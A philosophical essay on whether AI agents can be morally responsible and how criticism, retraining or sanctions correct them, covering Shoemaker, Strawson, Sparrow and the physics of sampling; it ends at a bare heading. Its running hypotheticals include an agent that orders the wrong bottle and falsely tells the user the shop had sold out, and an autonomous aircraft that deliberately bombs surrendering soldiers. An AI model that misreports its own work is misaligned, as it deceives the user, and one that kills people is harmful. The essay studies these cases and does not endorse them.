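# Moral responsibility and correction of AI agents that lack stable character

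## What holding someone responsible involves, and how a language model agent works

Someone is morally responsible for what they have done when they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. In an example from the philosophers Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, Randy promises Al that he will buy some bourbon. His usual route to work passes a liquor store, but on the way he starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and he remembers the bourbon only when he reaches his department. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* retells the story and notes that an apology from Randy seems in order and that Al might forgive him. Neither would make much sense if Randy were not responsible for forgetting.

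Al's complaint rests on two assumptions. He assumes that the lapse shows something about Randy, perhaps how little weight he gives to Al's requests, and that Randy will be much the same man next week. He also assumes that the complaint will do some good, because Randy will remember it the next time he drives past the shop. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take a series of actions toward a goal. It can give reasons for what it did and apologise fluently. But its operator can run the same model again from the start, copy it a thousand times or give it a different character, and its developer can retrain it. It is far from clear what would then be left of the thing that apologised. Whether anyone can blame such an agent, and whether criticism, training or penalties correct it as they correct people, depends on what blame requires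 of its target and on how these agents run.

### Three senses of responsibility

A person can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. Young children cause damage for which nobody thinks them morally responsible, and the same is sometimes true of adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. Most theorists say that a responsible agent must have had the right sort of control over the act and known certain things about it, such as what he was doing and why it might be wrong.

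Randy seems to fail on both counts, since he never decided to forget and did not know that he was forgetting. Murray and Vargas hold him responsible anyway, broadly because the mechanism that steers a person's attention is sensitive to reasons. On a leading model from cognitive science, this mechanism ranks the things a person could attend to by their expected value, given that person's aims. On a rival reading, when Randy passed the shop, the ranking was wrong given his own aims, so he acted in ignorance and may have an excuse. The dispute is open, but it could only start once somebody had looked at how attention works, and judging an AI agent's responsibility likewise requires looking at how the agent works.

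Besides causing something, an agent can be responsible for it in several senses, and Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes three. An action is attributable to an agent when it shows something about the agent's own values or attitudes. The agent is answerable for the action when others can properly ask the agent to justify it. The agent is accountable when others can properly impose blame, penalties or duties of repair on the agent for it.

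Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility: attributability, answerability and accountability. The mother of a serial killer may be unable to stop caring for her son even though she judges him worthless. Her love is attributable to her because it reveals much about who she is, but Shoemaker thinks it pointless to demand that she justify it, because it never rested on reasons. In a second example, George gives his wife Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary despite her heavy hints. He is answerable for this, and Martha is disappointed in him, but she feels no resentment and doesn't want him punished. In a companion example, Martha discovers that George has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. George is accountable for the affairs because he has flouted a demand that defines the marriage.

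An action can also be attributable to someone even if it would be unfair to hold them accountable for it. Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a sadistic tyrant like his father and is happy to be one. His cruelty is his own, but Wolf argues that it may be unfair to blame him because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Other philosophers would still blame JoJo because his cruelty reflects his own judgments, however he came by them. Of all these characters, JoJo is the closest to a trained language model, because someone else shaped his values.

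Smith (2012) rejects the three-way division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She suspects that the killer's mother does have reasons for her bond with him, which lie in their years of shared life, since a woman who gave the boy up at birth would presumably feel no such bond. Smith admits that examples like this will not settle the matter. Her better argument uses obsessive-compulsive disorder, which explains much of what a sufferer feels and does. If explaining someone's motives were enough for responsibility, sufferers would be responsible for the disorder, and hardly anyone believes that. Smith also argues that George does the same thing whether Martha sulks or shouts, so her reaction cannot change the kind of responsibility he bears. That seems right, though Shoemaker also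 ties accountability to the sort of demand that a person has broken, and the affairs do differ from the carnations in that respect.

The disagreement matters more for unusual agents than for George. If Smith is right, an agent that nobody can sensibly ask for a justification is not responsible in any sense. On Shoemaker's view, such an agent can be responsible in some senses and not others. *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that he developed the theory for people at the edges of ordinary responsibility, who may be open to some responses and not to others. Keeping the three words distinct has little downside, since someone who agrees with Smith can still use them to say so.

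The human who oversees an AI agent may also owe an answer for what happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies answerability to this person and puts her answer before any blame. If she can justify what happened, or excuse it by conceding the wrong while showing that she is not to blame, the matter normally ends there. If she can do neither, she may still be blamed.

### Resentment, management and the point of blame

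Blame usually involves feeling as well as judgment. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses to other people's good or ill will. If a man treads on someone's hand while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if he had done so out of contempt, but the victim resents the contempt in a way he does not resent the accident. Some pleas, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", excuse the act but leave the man open to resentment on other occasions. Others, such as "he's only a child", imply that he is not an appropriate target of such feelings at all. People tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude toward someone like that, and see something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". They can fight or even negotiate with such a person, but can only pretend to reason with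 him. People sometimes view ordinary adults this way too, for reasons of policy or to relieve the strain of dealing with them, though Strawson doubted that anyone could do so for long. His verbs describe fairly well what developers do with a language model, and the dispute is over whether any other attitude toward it is ever appropriate. He also held that asking for forgiveness partly means disowning, for the future, the attitude that one's action displayed, so an apology requires someone who has a future in which to keep to it.

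Philosophers also disagree about what justifies blame. A backward-looking justification appeals to what the agent deserves, as when Al may be cross because Randy let him down. A forward-looking one appeals to the good that blame does, such as a bottle on the table next time. Moritz Schlick held an extreme forward-looking view, arguing in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is only to ask where a punishment or reward must be applied if it is to work. R. Jay Wallace objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that blame is an attitude toward the particular person who did wrong, whereas a policy of securing good results covers anyone whom blame might influence. In exceptional cases, following such a policy could even mean blaming someone whom everyone knows to be innocent. Derk Pereboom, who does not believe that anyone deserves blame in the traditional sense, tries to keep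 the benefits of blame while avoiding this result. He would blame only people who have in fact acted wrongly, in order to protect victims, mend relationships and improve character. An AI agent can easily pass Schlick's test, which requires only that punishment or reward alter what the agent does, but deserving blame requires much more.

### How an agent runs

Suppose Al gives up on Randy and asks an AI agent to order the bourbon. The agent is built around a language model. Training sets the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed while the agent works, but the context changes. The context is all the text the model receives as input, which here includes the operator's instructions, a description of the available tools and Al's message. From the context, the model computes a probability for each possible next token,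 which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The agent produces plans, explanations and apologies in this same way, one token at a time.

The tools are ordinary programs. To use one, the model writes a request in a set format, such as a search of a shop's catalogue. The software around the model detects the request, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then continues, perhaps with a second request that places the order. This cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message or the software stops it.

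When the session ends, its context normally plays no further part, and the weights contain no record of Al's requests. Many agents therefore keep notes or memory files. The agent writes down what it may need later, such as that Al drinks bourbon and hates late deliveries. The software stores the file and puts the notes in the context at the start of the next session. These notes serve some of the functions of memory, but they are an external record that other people can edit or delete. The operator can also give them to a different model, which will continue from where they end.

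Computer scientists have long described agency as a loop much like this one, in which an agent observes the state of its surroundings, selects an action, reaches a new state and starts again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empirical approaches describes it as plausible, at least at first sight, that such an agent could satisfy the conditions of control and knowledge. The agent adjusts its actions to its circumstances and uses information about their likely results. But the entry calls it deeply implausible that a program which wins at Space Invaders deserves praise for saving the Earth's cities. Such a program may lack, among other things, long-term projects, a moral sense, consciousness and control over its own aims.

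A language model agent fits that list awkwardly. It can discuss right and wrong, which a game-playing program cannot, and philosophers can argue about whether that amounts to a moral sense. Its projects last as long as its context and notes do. Its aims come from its developers and from whoever writes its instructions. But according to the encyclopedia's entry, humans would probably fail too if responsibility required an agent to be the original source of its own aims. A language model agent also differs from the agent in the textbook loop in a way that matters for correction. The textbook agent learns from the results of its actions, but a language model agent's weights ordinarily stay the same while it works, so anything it learns on the job has to be kept as text.

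Some writers think the way a language model works rules out its being responsible. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a language model is fully described as a learned mapping from inputs to the probabilities of outputs, and that a random draw from those probabilities is not a choice. On this view, the apparent purpose in the model's words comes from people, as the meaning of a road sign does. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments and treats its actions as its own.

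The part of the argument about mechanism is weaker than it looks. A complete physical description of Randy's brain might not mention choice either, and Strawson argued that people would have no reason to stop resenting one another even if determinism were true. Keshet considers replies like these and rejects them, so the argument must rest on the requirement of commitment. That requirement is harder to dismiss, because if the agent tells Al that the bottle will arrive by Friday, there ought to be something on Friday that the promise still binds.

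*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides the wider literature into two camps. One accepts that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough. The other denies that current systems are moral agents, because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. The paper itself holds that accountability cannot pass to machines.

### Weights, instance and persona

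The promise to Al might bind the weights, the instance or the persona. The weights are a file that a company can store, copy and run on as many machines as it likes. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context. A popular model may have thousands of instances running at once, and Al has dealt with one of them. The persona is the character the model presents, including its name, manner and professed values. Training determines part of the persona, and the text in the context determines the rest.

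The name "Randy" refers at once to a brain, a man on his way to work and a familiar character, which hardly ever need separate names. An agent's weights, running instance and persona are easily separated. The same weights can present a courteous shop assistant to Al and a foul-mouthed pirate to somebody else at the same moment. A developer can put new weights under the old name and manner, and Al may not notice. Two instances with identical weights and an identical persona can't access each other's sessions unless the software passes something between them.

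This bears on attributability, which requires that an action reveal something about the agent's self. Suppose that the agent orders the wrong bottle and then tells Al, falsely, that the shop had sold out. The lie may come from a tendency in the weights that would show in any instance, in which case the developer owes an explanation. It may come from a persona, if the operator told the agent never to admit a mistake. Or it may be a fluke of one session that would not happen again in a hundred tries, in which case it reveals very little.

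### Three ways to correct an agent

Correction can be divided in a similar way. When Al tells Randy off, Randy will remember the reproach, may change his habits because of it and dislikes hearing it. For an AI agent, giving it the information, changing its habits and penalizing it are separate operations, often carried out by different people.

Criticism changes the agent's context. When Al writes that the agent got the order wrong and then lied about it, his message becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next words. The agent may immediately admit the error and order the right bottle. But the complaint doesn't affect instances serving other customers, and it affects this one only while the complaint, or some note of it, remains in the context.

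Training changes the model's weights. The developer may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it becomes more likely to report a failed order honestly. The change affects every instance that runs on the new weights, including those that serve people who never complained. The instance that lied to Al gains nothing from it and probably stopped running weeks ago. No one has to convince the agent of anything, which places training close to Strawson's objective attitude. The contrast with people is not clear-cut, though, because parents also train children, and on Vargas's account the practice of holding people responsible is justified by how well it develops their capacity for moral agency. Someone who holds that view could fairly ask whether training ever develops that capacity in a model.

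Sanctions attach penalties to an agent's actions. A platform might suspend its account, or a contract might make it forfeit a deposit when an order goes wrong. A fine deters Randy because he would rather keep the money. A penalty can influence a language model agent's conduct only if the context includes the prospect of that penalty when the model produces its next action, or if earlier training shaped the model's weights in response to similar penalties. Otherwise, the loss falls on whoever owns the account, and only the owner can learn from it.

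When an AI agent does harm, the questions are who or what acted, whether it could respond to reasons, and what would correct it. The actor could be the weights, a single instance, a persona, or the people who set it running. It could respond to reasons if a good enough reason to act otherwise would have changed what it did.

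## An autonomous weapon that commits a war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a pilotless aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft does this deliberately, not by mistake, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, perhaps to frighten the troops looking on, or even to avenge other robots that the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did the same thing would immediately face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who could be put on trial in this case, rules out the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and concludes that it would be unethical to use such weapons.

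Sparrow's conclusion depends on the principle that fighting justly requires someone to be morally and legally responsible for the deaths. He thinks that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them as vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for freak accidents in which nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with landmines.

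### The programmer and the officer

Sparrow accepts that the programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the air force that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow thinks that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

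Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier with less dramatic machines. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer hands control of a device to the user through a manual that sets out what the device will do. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This transfer of control fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it went into service. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like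 this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does.

He adds that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people have to infer this from its behaviour. He also says a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so they are part of how it works and not just a flaw in the product.

Only some of this applies to language model agents. Their weights are usually fixed, so a developer can test the same model that customers will run, which the elevator's manufacturer could not do. But no developer can test every context an agent will encounter, and it is still hard to tell what a model has learned except by watching what it does.

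The argument is weakest in what it infers from unpredictability. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a park can predict that it will bite someone, even if he can't predict whom. Matthias admits in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be at fault for selling it without a proper warning, though he treats that as a separate matter. Sparrow also concedes in a note that other people may share responsibility for the circumstances in which an autonomous agent acts. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies that AI must create a responsibility gap, argues that because developers often cannot know what a system will decide, they have to think harder than other engineers about what could go wrong. Anyone who neglects that duty is open to blame for the neglect.

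A developer may still have taken every reasonable care. Matthias observes that when nobody is at fault, society normally absorbs the loss and moves on, as it would if a NASA technician lost a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm. This seems fine for Mars vehicles and elevators, but it is much harder to accept for the deliberate killing of soldiers who were trying to surrender, so Sparrow's example is the better test.

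In a responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. Many supposed gaps will turn out to be cases where many people deserve some blame and it is hard to divide it among them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship was already unstable. An AI system that passes from a developer to an operator to a user will often make blame hard to divide in the same way.

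The officer who sent the aircraft out could be held responsible instead of the programmer. Armies already hold a commander responsible when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, and they could treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow thinks this misdescribes the weapon, because autonomous weapons, unlike shells, are valued for their ability to choose their own targets. If the aircraft really chose to bomb the soldiers, its orders did not determine what it would do, and he thinks it unfair to punish the officer for a decision the officer did not control. Human Rights Watch (2015) expects most commanders to escape legal liability too, because the doctrine of command responsibility covers superiors only if they knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it.

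This is the least convincing step in Sparrow's argument. He writes as though any responsibility the machine gained had to reduce the officer's. But a gangster who hires a killer is guilty of the murder even though the killer makes his own decisions. The comparison isn't exact, since the officer never ordered a massacre, but he did decide to send out a weapon that might commit one. The first commander whose aircraft bombs surrendering troops may have a decent excuse, but each new case makes it easier to prove that the next commander should have known the risk.

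### Punishing a machine

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow suggests that a state could dock a guilty machine's wages if it earned any, lock it up, give it electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. In his view, none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. A grieving relative who asks whether the machine has been punished enough will not be satisfied to hear that its gears need oil or that it can no longer play chess online. For the treatment to count as punishment, people would also have to feel that they had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out that another aircraft had dropped the bomb.

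A machine that met this standard would be a person in every way that matters morally. Armies would gain little by building it, since its destruction would be as bad as a soldier's death. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever qualify. He expects autonomous weapons to stay, for the foreseeable future, in roughly the position of child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but understand too little to deserve punishment. Armies can then either hold nobody responsible, which wrongs the dead, or blame the officer, who may not deserve it.

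Critics have focused on this part of the argument. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, labels it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, and *Punishing Robots* tries to solve Sparrow's problem through punishment of the machine itself. It is also unclear why punishment should matter so much. Sparrow reasons that whoever is responsible is a fitting target of blame, and therefore of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering. Yet Martha can properly ask George to explain the carnations without wanting him punished, so at most Sparrow has shown that the aircraft is not accountable.

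*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends a milder condition. It accepts that people can be responsible for things too trivial to punish, but sees no point in holding something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it mentally or physically. Being able to feel pain is not enough, since a dog feels pain and nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase. The chapter considers it absurd to hold present machines responsible, but uses a thought experiment to leave open whether future machines could be. A scientist replaces someone's cells one at a time with microchips that do exactly the same job, and it is not obvious that the person would ever stop feeling pain. However, "affect" is ambiguous, since criticism already affects a language model agent by changing what it writes next. The chapter means an effect on what something feels, and it needs a further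 argument to show that only this kind of effect counts.

People may want to punish someone, whatever philosophers decide about responsibility. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that injured people look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves to suffer. As robots take over more work, they will cause more of the injuries, and often nobody will fit that description. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap and thinks it is much harder to fill than a gap in legal liability. That is plausible, because an insurer can pay a victim's hospital bills but cannot take on the guilt for the injury. In Sparrow's story, an angry public would most likely want the officer punished.

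*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies by attacking the desire for retribution. It classes the intuitions behind that desire as deontological, meaning roughly that they concern what is right or due regardless of the consequences. It then applies a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by examining its origin. If the argument succeeds, people have no good reason to be troubled by the retribution gap. They would probably still be troubled by it, though, and Danaher's prediction is about what people will want.

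### Whether a machine can show ill will

Some philosophers think a machine could be to blame. The most serious defence of this view that Sparrow knew of was Daniel Dennett's 1997 essay "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?", about the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Dennett is also known for the "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. He holds that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. Sparrow uses the intentional stance to explain how his aircraft can have reasons, so he has already granted it something like a motive.

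In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some present and near-future AI systems are blameworthy, but only in the sense of attributability. Blaming something in this sense means judging it negatively for what it did and disapproving. This need not involve anger and does not license punishment, so their view is compatible with Sparrow's claim that nobody can punish a machine.

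Altehenger and colleagues compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. One dark night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane, with no room to drive around him. Turning back would take time, the passengers are deep in conversation, and nobody will know, so he drives over the man. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same single goal, registers the same facts and does the same thing. Travis's act shows that he is ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues see no good reason to say anything different about Tesber.

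They support this with a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, under which someone is blameworthy for an act if the act is explained by an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. An intrinsic desire is one that does not depend on a more basic desire. A combat drone whose only desire was to kill people would show ill will, and Tesber shows a lack of good will because it has no desire to avoid killing.

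This works only if a taxi can want things, and philosophers disagree about what wanting is. The standard functionalist theory treats a desire as a tendency to do whatever one believes will bring something about. Tesber has desires on this theory, since it tends to do whatever it calculates will raise profits. A related theory requires an inner state whose function is to produce such actions, and Altehenger and colleagues think that design or learning can give a state that function. On the reward theory that Arpaly and Schroeder favour, Louis wants people to smile at him if seeing a smile tends to set off a signal in his brain that strengthens whatever led up to it. Many AI systems learn from rewards in much this way. Machines have more difficulty meeting the theory that a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows which physical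 systems can have feelings, so even this theory doesn't show that machines lack desires.

A language model agent is a harder case than Tesber, whose one goal never changes, because the agent takes most of its goals from its context. If it pursues profit because its operator told it to, its desire for profit seems to depend on a more basic tendency to follow instructions, so it isn't intrinsic. Its intrinsic desires would have to be tendencies that training put into the weights and that persist when the instructions change. Developers may use rewards to train a model, but ordinarily nothing it does after deployment triggers a learning signal. A strict reading of the reward theory therefore has the odder result that the model can have desires during training but not once it is deployed. The answer for current agents depends on which theory of desire is right and on how stable a particular agent's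 tendencies are.

Explaining an action by a desire that the agent lacks is also difficult because not every absence explains an outcome. Crops can fail because the rains did not come, but nobody would say that they failed because aliens did not grant eternal life to every creature on Earth. Altehenger and colleagues therefore require that the agent could fairly easily have had the missing desire and would then have acted differently. Tesber meets this condition because an engineer could easily have given it a desire not to kill people. Toddlers and rattlesnakes do not meet it, because their biology rules out such a sophisticated desire, so they are not blameworthy under the theory.

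This is a strange distinction. An engineer could easily have made Tesber care about people in the road, which is an excellent reason to blame the engineer, but it is hard to see why it should make the taxi more blameworthy than the snake. Altehenger and colleagues also argue, as a fallback, that blaming a snake in so mild a sense would not be very objectionable, and they would probably do better to rely on that argument.

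However, they have a good reply to Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who argue that robots cannot be responsible because engineers gave them their characters, much as a manipulator might implant values in a person. Travis may be ruthless because he had a terrible childhood or because evil neuroscientists tampered with his brain. Either might make it unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. Anyone who thinks JoJo's cruelty is his own, despite his upbringing, should find this persuasive.

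### What blaming a machine would achieve

Even if the aircraft is a fitting target of disapproval, disapproving of it might achieve nothing. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, consider what blame does for people and ask which of those things it could still do when directed at a machine. They don't defend blaming machines as retribution, because they doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself and don't see how a reproach could harm a machine that feels nothing.

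Changing future behaviour looks more promising. A supervisor could review complaints and reprogram the system, or the system could learn from complaints directly. Altehenger and Menges even think that machines might respond better than people, who often fail to do what they know they ought to do, or answer criticism by blaming someone else. This assumes that a system will act on what it has learned, which only experiments can show.

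Blame can also start a conversation about what happened. Altehenger and Menges doubt that existing systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take part, because these systems cannot explain or justify how they reached their decisions. But people can talk to one another about what a machine did, as they still discuss the crimes of long-dead slaveholders. Blame can also serve as protest, even if the machine doesn't understand it. Pedestrians who condemn a self-driving car for putting speed before their safety are standing up for themselves, and someone who condemns it on their behalf signals solidarity with them. Finally, blame lets people adjust their relationships. An employer who finds that his butler has been careless with the staff rota may give the job to someone else, and he could do the same with software.

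Much of this is true, but it does little to show that the machine is an appropriate target for blame. The conversation, the protest and the show of solidarity would work just as well if the pedestrians condemned the car's manufacturer. The comparison with slaveholders is also awkward, because they were responsible people while they lived. Altehenger and Menges recognise that blaming a machine may let the real culprit off too easily, and they claim only that there is some reason to blame it, which other considerations may outweigh. Of the benefits they list, only the change in behaviour requires the machine to take in what people say.

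Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, thinks the objective attitude is the right one toward AI systems in all three senses of responsibility. Their actions are not attributable to them, because they care about nothing, and any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. They are not answerable, because they can give only technical explanations, not judgments about what was worth doing. They are not accountable, because they cannot weigh other people's interests or see what they did from the victim's side. Tollon imagines his phone failing just as he is about to order discounted running shoes. He may want to throw it at the wall, but the phone has not slighted him, and taking revenge on it would be absurd.

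His case is strongest on accountability, where Altehenger and colleagues do not disagree with him. On attributability, it doesn't help him that other people supplied the machine's values, just as Travis's childhood doesn't make Travis any less ruthless. He needs the claim that machines care about nothing, which depends on whether caring takes more than the right pattern of behaviour and inner states. His argument about answerability is out of date, because it relies on older systems that could offer only technical explanations, and a language model agent will defend its conduct in moral terms. Its fluency doesn't prove that its words express a judgment, but he can no longer use the limits of older systems to show that they don't.

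Tollon allows for a more modest kind of answerability, taken from the philosopher Daniel Tigard. A system could recognise when people want an answer and give them a useful one, as Netflix might tell a viewer why it recommended a show. He also warns that companies could design answers that satisfy customers but gloss over the product's faults.

The objective attitude allows for correction, since Strawson said that it involves training and treatment, among other things. Sparrow leaves room for correction too. He thinks punishment must involve suffering because retribution requires it and deterrence probably does too, but he concedes in a note that suffering may not be necessary if the aim is to educate and rehabilitate offenders. After the bombing, engineers could retrain the aircraft until it stopped attacking people who surrender, then install the new software in every other aircraft of the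 same type. If it ran on a language model, a survivor could tell it that what it did was murder, and it could reply. None of this requires the aircraft to feel anything. Sparrow's argument does not settle whether the retraining or the rebuke would reform the system that dropped the bombs or replace it with a better-behaved one.

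## One prompt run twice on the same model

Randy forgot to buy the bourbon, and nobody can put him back in his car just before the liquor store to see whether he would forget it again. The operator of a language model agent can easily run this kind of test by restoring the context as it stood before the action and running the model again. The agent may or may not repeat what it did, and either result can look like a reason not to blame it. If it repeats the action every time, it apparently had no choice, while if it does something else, the original action looks like an accident.

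### How a model picks a word

Suppose Al's agent has ordered the wrong bottle and is writing to him about it. It has got as far as "Your order went wrong because". The next word might be "I", which would lead to "I picked the wrong bottle", or "the", which would lead to the false claim that the shop had sold out. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

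P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

Here s(w) is the score of token w, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, a number the operator usually sets.

Let the honest word, "I", have a score of 2 and the dishonest word, "the", a score of 1, and ignore all other tokens. At T = 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the honest word has a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 0.88. At T = 0.1, the dishonest word comes up about once in 22,000 draws. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. Operators can also limit the draw to certain tokens, such as the 40 most probable, or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 0.9.

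An operator can therefore make this agent honest more often by lowering the temperature, without changing its weights or giving it any reason to be honest. If the lying answer had the higher score, the same change would make the agent lie more often. So if anything here shows what the agent values, it is the scores, which determine how it behaves over many runs. One sampled word is only weak evidence of those scores.

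### Why identical runs diverge

The software gets its random draws from a generator that computes a sequence of numbers from a starting value, called the seed. The same seed produces the same draws. A chatbot answers the same question differently on different days because each request gets a new seed. At temperature zero the software makes no random draws, so two runs should match, but they often don't.

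The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them affects the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the chip adds its numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, so what the agent writes to Al can depend on how many other people are using the service at the same moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, gives this explanation. Engineers commonly blame the many cores of a graphics chip, which work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, but the paper rejects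 that account because the server computes exactly the same results when given exactly the same set of requests.

Thinking Machines asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new code was slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement.

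Differences like these can matter more than a choice between Queens and New York City. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips also affect the output. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A tiny rounding difference in an early token can change the working that follows and lead to a different answer. Still, engineers can now choose to make a model's output exactly repeatable, with known drawbacks, at least on a fixed set of machines.

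### Whether repeatability is an excuse

Many people believe that someone is responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Philosophers call this the principle of alternative possibilities. An agent that runs at temperature zero on repeatable software seems to clearly fail this condition, because its weights and context determine every word it produces.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample. Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will interfere with his brain and make him do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does not interfere. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

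In an ongoing dispute, critics ask how Black can know what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes determinism, and anyone who thinks determinism excuses people will excuse Jones too. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided the other way before Black stepped in. A similar story about Al's agent has the same weakness. An operator installs a filter that would replace any confession with the sold-out story, but the agent tells that story without the filter's help. The lie seems to reveal as much about the agent as it would if there were no filter, though a critic could say the agent was still able to write a confession for the filter to catch.

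Compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, don't have to rely on Frankfurt. When people excuse Jones, they point to something specific, such as a push, a threat or a mistake about the facts. They can't excuse him just because earlier events caused his decision, since that would excuse everyone. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. They may be wrong, but anyone who excuses an AI agent because its software is deterministic needs an argument that doesn't also excuse Randy.

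List keeps the principle of alternative possibilities but reinterprets it. At the level of logic gates, a computer's present state may allow only one next state. At the level of beliefs and goals, many different gate-level states count as the same state, and they can lead to different actions. He argues that these higher-level alternatives are the ones that matter for free will. The Feynman experiment is an example, since the same model given the same question could write either birthplace. But few people would say that the model chose between Queens and New York City, so such alternatives are not enough by themselves. List's account therefore depends mostly on his other conditions, which concern goals and control.

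Exact repetition may help someone who wants to hold an agent responsible. On an old compatibilist account, a person could have done otherwise if they would have done otherwise had they wanted to. Whether this is true of a particular person is largely guesswork. But an investigator can directly test whether a repeatable agent responds to a particular reason by restoring the context, adding a line to tell the agent that Al has already checked the shop's stock, and seeing whether the lie disappears. Nothing else has changed, so any difference must come from that line.

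Randomness gives the agent alternatives but no control over which of them occurs. At T = 1, Al's agent confesses in 73 runs out of 100 and lies in 27. If it lies, it differs from an honest agent with the same weights and context only by a randomly generated number. Critics object in the same way to the idea that chance events in the brain would make people free. If a random event had made Randy remember the bourbon, he would have been lucky but no freer. Running the agent at temperature zero hides its tendency to lie in about a quarter of such cases but doesn't remove it, and people can reasonably fault the agent for that tendency rather than for a particular lie.

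### Keshet's argument from commitment

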